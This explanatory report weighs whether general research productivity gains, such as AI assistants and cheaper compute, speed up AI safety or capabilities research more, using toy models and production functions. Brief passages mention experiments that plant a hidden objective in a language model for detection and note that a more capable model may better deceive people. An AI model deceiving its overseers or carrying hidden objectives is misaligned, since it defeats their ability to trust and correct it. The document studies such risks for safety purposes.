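# Do general gains in machine learning research productivity favour safety or capabilities?

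## What the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence is built with it, including chatbots and agents that write software. Researchers in companies, universities and government institutes work on these systems for two broad purposes. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost, while safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm.

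Safety and capabilities research use the same programming languages, the same sorts of chip and much of the same published literature, so a better tool or a cheaper chip can speed up both. A general boost is an improvement that raises research productivity without being aimed at either. The question is which of the two gains more from it. One such boost now comes from AI itself. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes how companies increasingly use their own systems to help build the next generation.

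### Two kinds of research, and a case in between

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop about the use of AI in AI research, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Each environment is a practice task with a scoring rule, and training strengthens whatever the model did that scored well. This is a clear example of capabilities research. A less obvious example is the search for a training recipe that needs less computing power. If a team can reach last year's benchmark score with half of last year's computing power, it has doubled compute efficiency by the measure proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,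 2026). The resulting model does nothing new, but the company can use the saved computing power to train a larger one.

On the safety side, Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which one group of researchers plants a hidden objective in a language model and another group tries to detect it. These experiments give some idea of whether current methods would catch a model that had picked up a bad objective by accident. A second project concerns misuse. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of how well removing hazardous material from training data works for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and alter. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training by someone who downloads the model might undo its effect.

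Safety research includes several different kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a model, oversight involves monitoring what a system does as it runs, and evaluations test for dangerous abilities or tendencies. A general gain in research productivity may help one of these a great deal and another hardly at all.

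Some work is hard to classify as safety or capabilities research. Toner and colleagues describe "LLM-as-a-judge", a technique in which a large language model grades the output of AI systems in place of a person. Companies use it on a massive scale to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade solutions to problems. The definitions classify research by its purpose, so whether making the judge more accurate counts as safety research depends on what the researcher built it for. If a safety team builds a judge to catch harmful answers and a training team then borrows it to grade mathematics, the project was safety research and the training team's use of the judge is a spillover.

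We can sort research by its purpose, but its effect can differ from that purpose. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, gives the example of a more capable language model that is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" only for work that improves capabilities, while Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research. A figure for how much AI has sped up "AI R&D" may therefore contain no information about safety.

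### The research cycle and its inputs

Chan and colleagues divide the work into four stages, and safety and capabilities research both go through them. The team trying to detect a hidden objective, for example, first chooses an idea, usually from more candidate methods than it has time to try. It then writes the code, which in this case includes generating data and training the model that will carry the planted objective. Next it runs the experiment. This may only require starting a program, but a large run has to be spread over many machines, and someone has to watch for failures and respond to them. Finally, the team interprets the result, working out whether the method found the objective or the model happened to leave an easy clue. The answer suggests the next idea, and the cycle repeats.

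A team looking for a cheaper training recipe goes through the same cycle. Toner and colleagues cite a small study of AI researchers that adds two activities, communicating results and studying other people's work. One team's cycle feeds into another's through these two activities.

AI is used more in some stages of research than in others. According to AISI's primer, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

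The cycle has five inputs. Labour, from people and increasingly from AI agents, goes into every stage. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from that used to train the final model or serve customers. It always has rival uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which all compute goes to customers, capabilities research or safety research, so more for one means less for the others. Its baseline assumes that capabilities research gets half of the total and safety research a twentieth.

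Access to models is an input because researchers both study models and use them as assistants. Some safety work requires access to a model's internals as well as its answers. Staff at the leading companies have a head start in using models as assistants, because they often work with new models before release. Feedback lets a researcher tell real progress from apparent progress, and it is better when it does so reliably and with few resources. The last input is published knowledge, which supplies many of the ideas and saves a team from repeating others' work.

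A team with plenty of one input can still be held back by a shortage of another. For example, a hundred tireless programmers are of limited use to a group that has to wait a week for chips.

### Four general boosts

Experiment tooling is the software that surrounds an experiment, and different tools affect different inputs. AISI has released several such tools. Inspect, a framework for testing language models that it made public in 2024, saves labour because researchers who use it do not have to build their own. A newer tool called optstop saves compute by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continuing where uncertainty is high. Transect improves feedback by helping an evaluator follow what an agent did and check an interpretation against the transcript. AISI made these tools for its own evaluations, but much of what they do would also help a company that only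 wants to know how skilled its model is.

AI assistants and agents add labour, so far mostly by writing code. Chan and colleagues also point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Agents also use compute. Many copies can work in parallel and around the clock, but only if there are chips to run them.

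When compute gets cheaper, the same budget buys more or larger experiments. AI labour also gets cheaper, because agents run on chips too. An organisation still has to decide how to divide the extra capacity between safety and capabilities.

Faster publication through preprints, open code and quick summaries lets teams use each other's results sooner. This works only for results that people choose to release, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a race between developers encourages secrecy, since each wants to keep competitors from copying its ideas.

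### Why the order of discoveries matters

The worry behind the question predates the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) observed that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but for a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal to humanity. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of new biological weapons.

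Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the idea into the literature on innovation policy in *Differential technology development*. Their model case is low-emission energy, which governments promoted to displace a more harmful technology. The approach requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. In the original abstract they proposed a "responsible innovation principle", but in the 2023 revision they more modestly offered one lens among others for generating policy options.

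In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World could have escaped its great epidemics, even though the same two technologies would have existed in the end. A current example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which several organisations are racing to put in place before such computers can break today's codes. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to AI, saying that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a method of ensuring its safety.

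The broader term "differential progress" covers research as well as finished technology. It means that protective work advances faster than risky work.

General productivity gains fit this approach awkwardly. Sandberg warns that it works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed. Bostrom considered advances that help offence and defence equally, and called them neutral from a security perspective unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them. That label may not apply to research, because offence and defence confront each other year after year, while a safety method has to exist by the time the system that needs it does.

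### Three meanings of "favours safety"

People who say that a boost favours safety may be making any of three claims.

On one reading, the question is about pace: a general productivity gain favours safety if it multiplies the yearly output of safety research by a larger factor than that of capabilities research. Researchers can study this fairly directly by asking safety teams and other teams how much faster they work, or by timing both on suitable tasks.

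Another claim concerns S(L), the amount of safety work researchers have completed when AI first reaches a given level of capability, L. The boost favours safety in this sense if it increases S(L). The measure uses a capability level instead of a calendar date because the boost may also make AI reach L sooner. *Against racing to AGI* gives a simple illustration. If AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so less safety progress accumulates by every level. The illustration holds the pace of safety work fixed, whereas a general boost would change it. Comparing how much the boost speeds up safety and capabilities research is also not enough to determine whether S(L) increases, because the arrival of L also depends on things that research productivity barely affects, such as how quickly companies can build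 data centres.

Which level to pick depends on where the danger lies. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, with its "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range, so the levels that matter for S(L) are those near that point. Only work that extends the safety range counts, however many papers other work produces.

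The third claim is that total risk falls. A larger speedup for safety research is not enough to establish this. In Carlsmith's model, safety progress is one of three factors. Developers also need risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step is, and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when a step is too dangerous. A good test for hidden objectives is of little help if the company releases the model regardless of the result. There are also many developers, and one developer's ability to build safely gives limited protection against others who lack it.

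Some of the risk lies outside technical research. *Against racing to AGI* lists problems that progress in machine learning is unlikely to solve by itself, such as keeping powerful systems away from people who would misuse them and reaching a political agreement between the United States and China. Legislation and public deliberation also take time. Even if a boost tripled the pace of safety research and only doubled that of capabilities research, parliaments could have far less time to act than before.

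Conversely, a boost that helps capabilities more could in principle lower total risk, if the resulting AI removes other dangers. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence was worth having early because it could shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanotechnology and no adequate defence against it. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress might spur policymakers to act, although it might equally push them into hasty, badly informed rules.

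The main measure in this report is how much safety work is finished before AI reaches a given level of capability. Unlike a comparison of speedups, it accounts for changes in when AI reaches that level. Researchers can estimate it largely from evidence about research, whereas estimating total risk would also require forecasting treaties, elections and the behaviour of rival companies.

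## What happens if both speed up equally

How much safety work is finished before AI reaches a given level of capability depends on how much researchers do each year and how many years they have. A general productivity gain raises the yearly output but shortens the time. If it speeds up safety and capabilities research by the same factor, the two effects cancel out.

Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away and safety researchers complete one unit of work a year, so they will finish ten units before it arrives. If a new tool doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, the capability arrives in five years, and safety researchers still finish ten units, at two a year. If the tool instead triples the speed of safety research and doubles that of capabilities research, they finish fifteen units in those five years. If it doubles the speed of safety research and triples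 that of capabilities research, the capability arrives in three years and four months, and they finish fewer than seven units.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technological progress in every sector usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because the world spends less time at each level of technology. This reduces the danger from technologies that pose a risk for as long as they exist, such as nuclear arsenals. Other risks come from the transition to a new technology. In a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they find that merely bringing these transitions forward leaves the total risk from them unchanged. But if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous.

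The calculation assumes that doubling the speed of capabilities research halves the time left, which may be too pessimistic. If companies still need years to build data centres, the deadline might move only from ten years to seven, and doubling the speed of safety research as well would produce fourteen units of safety work. But some boosts may increase the amount of safety work needed. Bostrom made this argument about cheaper hardware in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he expected more computing power to let developers build machine intelligence with less understanding of it, and expected them to rely more on brute force. Ten units of safety work might then no longer be enough.

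### Steps that must follow one another

The best-known objection to the simple calculation concerns serial work, which must be done in sequence and so does not get proportionally faster as people are added. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, raised this objection to the common argument that research which advances both alignment and capabilities is good on balance because it advances alignment more.

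Soares imagined that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away and work on all four chunks starts now, there is one year to spare. Research that brings AGI forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

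The serial work Soares had in mind is mostly conceptual. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of largely solitary thought. He also observed that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and that it can take a new generation, trained in the old framework but not attached to it, to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a five-year crash programme will fail however large it is. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide up, since many people can make observations at once.

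Soares called this a toy model and offered no measurements to support the 25 years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord counted serial depth as a reason to start research early, but it was the factor he was least certain of. The examples of serial chains he knew from the business literature lasted a couple of years at most. Business projects may be a poor guide to basic science, though, and Soares's own examples come from physics and mathematics.

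Even if the figures are right, what they imply about a general boost depends on whether it speeds up each researcher or only adds capable staff. Suppose the boost brings AGI forward from 26 years to 13. If every researcher works twice as fast, each 25-year chunk takes twelve and a half years, and the researchers still finish with six months to spare. If the boost only adds staff, the chunks still take 25 years and finish twelve years too late, however quickly the new staff complete everything else.

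The difference between faster researchers and more researchers came up in an older exchange about economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) expected work on friendly AI ("FAI", meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity) to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight, while developers of unfriendly AI could combine many separate pieces. Work on unfriendly AI would then be easier to divide among many people, and slower growth would give safety more time. One commenter objected that a slowdown only delays the outcome if it leaves the proportions of work unchanged, which is the same simple calculation applied to a slowdown instead of a speedup.

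Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, replied that Yudkowsky had the effect of growth on serial work backwards. If the population stays about the same, each person in a richer economy gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, without a successor having to start from scratch. Growth in effect gives people more time for serial work. Grace allowed that growth might speed up some activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but saw no obvious reason to believe it.

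For AI assistants, that possibility deserves more weight than Grace gave it. An assistant that writes code in minutes may leave the thinking between experiments as slow as before, but one that also does some of the thinking could greatly shorten a serial chunk, since AI systems can work much faster than people, as Chan and colleagues point out.

Experiments are harder to shorten. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires technical advances such as faster chips.

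AI could shorten the wait for a new generation of researchers, because a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knew and needs no years of education. But the copies also share the original's biases. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If alignment needs a new way of seeing the problem, a thousand copies that share the old way may not find it. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, but says today's teams of AI systems are much less varied.

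A large speedup of some steps can therefore still leave a chunk too long. Suppose assistants make ten of the 25 years go four times as fast and do nothing for the other 15. The chunk then takes 17.5 years, which misses a 13-year deadline. Speeding up those ten years even more would not solve this, because the other 15 alone exceed the deadline.

### Capabilities research has serial steps too

Serial steps put safety at a disadvantage only if safety research has more of them than capabilities research does. Trammell's example of serial work is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same structure. Trammell argues that at any moment only so many researchers can work on a problem without duplicating one another's work,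 and that standard models of automated research omit this limit. If research reaches the limit, a million AI researchers will bring the deadline forward by less than one would expect from their number.

Nobody has shown that the limit is tighter for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on a view of what alignment requires that others in the field do not share. An answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites an interview in which Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models from human feedback, appears to reject the claim. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated a chance of under 1% that every step of the argument holds. Yudkowsky thought such estimates were misleading because almost any event looks improbable when split into enough steps.

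Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running the same experiment on an alignment problem would allow a comparison. Until someone does this, the serial argument is most persuasive to people who already believe that alignment needs a new theory. It is much weaker for evaluations or monitoring, where much of the work is experimental and many teams can work at once.

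### The growth of the safety field

The number of safety researchers grows each year, so an earlier deadline arrives when there are fewer of them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. It puts the total at roughly 600 in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Better research tools do not obviously make people change careers sooner, and new recruits still need experienced researchers to train them. Ord thought that an hour spent early on attracting people to the field could produce a hundred hours of work later, but this growth takes time.

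The effect looks large in the earlier example. A field that starts at one unit a year and grows by 21% a year completes about 30 units in ten years. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, recruitment continues at its old pace, and the deadline moves to five years, the total falls to about 17 units. To get back to 30, safety research would have to go about 3.6 times as fast while capabilities research went twice as fast.

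But this calculation includes growth in the safety field and not in the capabilities field. A commenter on the field growth analysis noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the yearly number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. The commenter guessed from this that the capabilities field grows by 30–40% a year.

Growth in capabilities staff changes the result, because much of the capabilities work in those ten years would have happened near the end, when the teams were largest. If staff grows 35% a year, doubling everyone's productivity moves the deadline from ten years to a little under eight, rather than to five as it would without staff growth. Safety researchers then finish about 36 units, compared with 30 without the boost. If both fields grew at the same rate, the safety total would stay at 30.

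In general, an equal boost makes a given amount of capabilities research happen earlier, so what matters is the relative size of the two fields at that earlier time. This hurts safety if its share of researchers is rising, because it loses later years in which its share would have been larger, and helps if its share is falling. The usual worry about field growth therefore assumes that safety's share is rising, but these figures suggest that it is falling.

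The figures are too rough to settle the question. OpenAI's headcount includes many people who do no research, and paper counts don't measure staff numbers. The safety estimate covers people at organisations known for safety work, and a researcher who commented on it thought it missed a good deal of work at universities. A change in policy or public concern could also quickly shift staff towards safety. Still, the growth of the safety field alone is weak evidence that equal speedups harm safety.

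### Laws and institutions

Legislatures and international bodies have not shown that they can speed up along with research. Chan and colleagues note that it already takes years to understand what a new technology does and develop a response. Faster AI progress could also displace workers before they have time to retrain.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the ideas and technologies of 1925 to 2025, including the atomic bomb, arriving within a single decade. In reality, 23 years passed between the first use of atomic bombs and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. At ten times the speed, diplomats would have a little over two years to reach the treaty at the same stage of technology. If a deadline shrank from ten years to five, an agreement that takes six years to negotiate would no longer be finished in time, and doubling the number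 of diplomats would hardly help.

These delays do not reduce the amount of safety research finished by the deadline, but they affect whether anyone puts it to use.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful about policy. They argue that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety, so faster growth can lead governments to take risk seriously sooner. In their 2024 paper, acceleration typically raises risk only when policy fails badly enough or when the acceleration itself adds to the danger. They are somewhat more guarded in the abstract of the 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), where they write that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast, for example if institutions need a fixed number of years to respond.

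AI may speed up some of this work. Chan and colleagues mention better forecasting as one way it could help institutions adapt, and an assistant can draft a bill overnight. But elections, court cases and building trust between rival governments will probably take about as long as they do now. According to the summary in Forethought's *Our research*, people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems, and can make useful preparations today.

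### When early work is worth less

The simple calculation so far counts each year of safety work equally. Several researchers think later work is worth more, because it can use stronger models and a clearer understanding of the danger. If so, losing some of the early years matters less than the calculation suggests.

Christiano gives an example from his own experience in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Christiano hoped to move on to more ambitious methods, such as having models debate each other or splitting a hard question into parts that people can check. He expected these to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, but says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. One objection to the early work,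 which he found fairly compelling, is that researchers could have waited and meanwhile concentrated on approaches that work better with small models. He also expects most effective safety work to come when people have systems that are much closer to being dangerous and can show deceptive behaviour.

Ord had reached a more general version of this view in 2014. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future, and that early research may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. He thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He made an exception for work that changes the direction of a field or helps it grow, which he thought could be worth ten times as much if done early.

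A discount of this size makes the timing of a boost important. In the ten-year example, if models are too weak for most useful safety work during the first eight years, so that each unit counts for a tenth, the total value is 0.8 from those years plus 2 from the last two, or 2.8. A boost to capabilities alone that halves the first eight years reduces the total to 2.4, a loss of about 14%. One that halves the last two years reduces it to 1.8, a loss of about 36%, even though it removes only one year instead of four.

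Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey expected human-level AI around 2040, so his figure of a tenth reflects decades of uncertainty about which dangers would matter. A similar discount would be hard to justify for research on current models, which already give safety researchers plenty to study. The argument also doesn't show that companies should hurry towards stronger models. An equal speedup halves the time with strong models as well as the time before them, so the safety work is worth the same as it would be without the speedup.

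Soares had anticipated the argument for reaching stronger models sooner. He imagined a capabilities researcher who says that alignment will be easier with an artificial mind to study, and that talent and money will arrive once the danger is visible. Soares doubted that much time would remain by then, because secrets leak and several groups tend to make the same discoveries. Even with many more researchers, he thought, there would not be enough time for the work that has to be done in sequence.

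### Faster AI labour before the deadline

The strongest reply to Soares is that AI systems may be doing the research by then. OpenAI proposed a plan like this in 2022, in which AI assistants would become good at alignment research and then help align their more powerful successors. If such systems outnumber human researchers and also think faster, they could get through serial reasoning that would take people a generation.

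The gain for safety depends on how much the same systems speed up capabilities research. Suppose that after eight years AI agents make safety research ten times as fast but do not speed up capabilities research. The last two years then yield 20 units of safety work, for a total of 28. If the agents make both ten times as fast, the remaining two years of capabilities work take about ten weeks. Safety researchers do two units in that time, so the total is ten, the same as with no speedup.

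Although the total is the same, ten weeks leaves much less time than two years for the few steps that do not speed up. If people need eight weeks to review a safety result before acting on it, the review takes up most of the ten weeks, when it would have been a minor delay over two years. The larger an equal speedup is, the more the outcome depends on these steps.

### The break-even condition

A general boost favours safety if it multiplies the yearly output of useful safety work by more than it divides the time left. To write this as a formula, let r be the amount of safety work done in a year and T the number of years left without the boost. Let s be the factor by which the boost speeds up safety research, and c the factor by which it shortens the time left. The safety work finished by the deadline changes from r × T to

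(s × r) × (T / c) = r × T × (s / c),

so the boost breaks even when s = c. The factor c describes the deadline, so it can be smaller than the speedup of capabilities research.

If the boost has no effect on a share f of yearly safety output and speeds up the rest by s, the break-even condition becomes

f + (1 − f) × s = c.

If the time before the deadline halves and a quarter of safety output is unaffected by the speedup, the rest has to be produced about 2.3 times as fast to keep the total the same. If half is unaffected, the rest has to be produced three times as fast.

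This version still lets researchers make up for slow work in one area by doing more in another. Where a chain of steps is indispensable, there is a separate condition. If the chain contains u years of steps that nothing speeds up and v years of steps that the boost makes k times as fast, researchers finish in time only if

u + v / k ≤ T / c.

In Soares's example with the deadline halved, a chain that used to take 25 years has to fit into 13. If five of the original 25 years cannot be shortened, the other 20 have to fit into eight, which requires a 2.5-fold speedup.

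## Labour and compute: which input holds each kind of research back

The break-even condition compares two speedups, s and c, but does not explain where they come from. A general boost usually adds to one of the inputs to research, such as labour or experiment compute, and its effect depends on how short of that input researchers were. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. The simplest one for research is

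R = L^a × C^(1−a).

Here R is a year's research output, L is labour and C is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of its level before the boost, so all three start at 1. The exponent a is the labour share, between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, 1% more labour with the same compute gives about 0.5% more research. The exponent on compute, 1 − a, works the same way. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output.

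Suppose the labour share is 0.5 for capabilities research and 0.8 for safety research. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to reflect the common view that safety research depends more on people and less on chips. Ten times the labour multiplies the output of capabilities research by 10^0.5, or 3.2, and that of safety research by 10^0.8, or 6.3. Four times the compute multiplies capabilities output by 2 and safety output by only 1.3.

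If the deadline moves in proportion to capabilities research, the extra labour roughly doubles the safety work finished in time, because it makes safety research 6.3 times as fast and capabilities research only 3.2 times. The extra compute alone reduces that work by about a third. AI assistants therefore favour safety research, which is shorter of labour, while cheaper compute favours capabilities research. If both boosts arrive together, safety research goes 8.3 times as fast and capabilities research 6.3 times, so about 30% more safety work is finished in time than with neither.

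A labour share can also be read as a share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company gets its research as cheaply as possible, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. If moving a dollar from chips to salaries produced more research, the company would move it, and would keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of research. A labour share of 0.8 therefore describes a team that spends four dollars on people for every dollar on experiment compute, and a share of 0.5 describes a team that spends the same on each.

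### When labour cannot replace compute

Taken literally, the simple formula implies that enough researchers sharing a single chip could match a well-equipped laboratory. Economists measure how far one input can make up for a lack of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A more general formula includes it:

R = (a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, this becomes the simple formula. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. Below 1 they replace each other poorly, and at 0 extra labour adds nothing unless compute grows too. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to

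R = 1 / (a/L + (1−a)/C).

This version can be read in terms of time. Suppose half of each capabilities project is people's work and half is waiting for experiments. If people become ten times as fast, their work takes a twentieth of the project's original time, and the waiting stays the same. The project then takes 0.55 of its original time, so output rises by a factor of 1.8. Output could at most double, however fast people became. For safety research with a weight of 0.8 on labour, the same tenfold change raises output by a factor of 3.6, and the limit is a factor of 5.

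| Boost | Elasticity σ | Capabilities output | Safety output | Safety work finished by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 1 | × 3.2 | × 6.3 | × 2.0 |
| Ten times the labour | 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 3.6 | × 2.0 |
| Four times the compute | 1 | × 2.0 | × 1.3 | × 0.66 |
| Four times the compute | 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.2 | × 0.74 |

Poor substitution between labour and compute makes both speedups from labour much smaller, but it hardly changes how they compare at this size of boost. It matters more for larger boosts. A hundred times the labour multiplies the safety work finished by the deadline by 4 when σ is 1, and by 2.4 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can raise this multiplier above 2.5, the ratio of the two ceilings.

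The table also uses the same σ for safety and capabilities research, but σ may differ between them. Suppose capabilities researchers can replace large experiments with careful small ones, so that their σ is 1, while safety researchers need large models and have a σ of 0.5. Ten times the labour then gives 3.2 times the capabilities output and 3.6 times the safety output. A hundred times the labour gives 10 times the capabilities output but only 4.8 times the safety output, even though safety research has the higher labour share.

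### Evidence on substitution

The most direct estimate of σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method uses changes in prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, and a company that cannot will buy little more. In their equation,

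ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ%.

The result was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. But frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep growing, and a company may need experiments that grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which measured research compute by the number of experiments near frontier scale it could run instead of by its amount. The result was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this version labour and experiments hardly replace each other.

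The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls to a quarter while the largest training runs become ten times as large, an experiment at frontier scale costs two and a half times as much. Over the decade, the companies' spending on compute grew relative to wages. If they needed compute itself, they responded to its falling price by buying so much more that their spending rose, as one would expect if compute is a good substitute for labour. If they needed frontier experiments, they kept paying as the price rose because labour could not replace them.

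Neither estimate is very reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both. The second version is especially sensitive to this assumption, since a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

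*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with other economists, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a baseline of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. The baseline comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth, and similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values are based on how labour and capital replace each other across the economy, so they are weak evidence about AI laboratories. In addition, Tadepalli uses "compute" to mean the compute that runs AI researchers, and the model leaves out the possibility that experiments hold research back.

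Much depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve their methods, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that supports this concern. It found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. A company that tested only small models would have missed much of this gain. But the difference may also exist because companies had ever more compute and looked for algorithms that would use it. With less compute, they might have found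 different algorithms.

All of these estimates are for whole companies, which mostly do capabilities research. The σ of safety research is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers of safety teams could answer the same questions. Asking about larger changes would also help, because the effect of σ is hard to see when labour only doubles. With the illustrative shares, twice the labour gives 74% more safety research when σ is 1 and 67% more when it is 0.5, a difference too small for a manager to notice. Ten times the labour gives 6.3 times as much safety research when σ is 1 and 3.6 times as much when it is 0.5.

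### What companies spend on experiments

The labour share of capabilities research is easier to estimate, because some companies have published their spending. Epoch AI compiled the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose them when they went public. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on compute for research and development. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff made up 25% of the total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The figure is at most 41% for Anthropic, which spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Its true share is probably well below that, because the estimate counts all other expenses as staff costs.

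Part of this compute went into the final training runs for released models, which are not experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that part at 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over periods close to those in the accounts. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Excluding the final runs raises the staff share at the two Chinese companies to about 30%. The share for research labour is lower, since many of the staff sell products or run offices.

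OpenAI's accounts point the same way. According to TechSpot, the company's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing power. Even if all the rest had gone on salaries, labour would have been less than half of the 2025 total.

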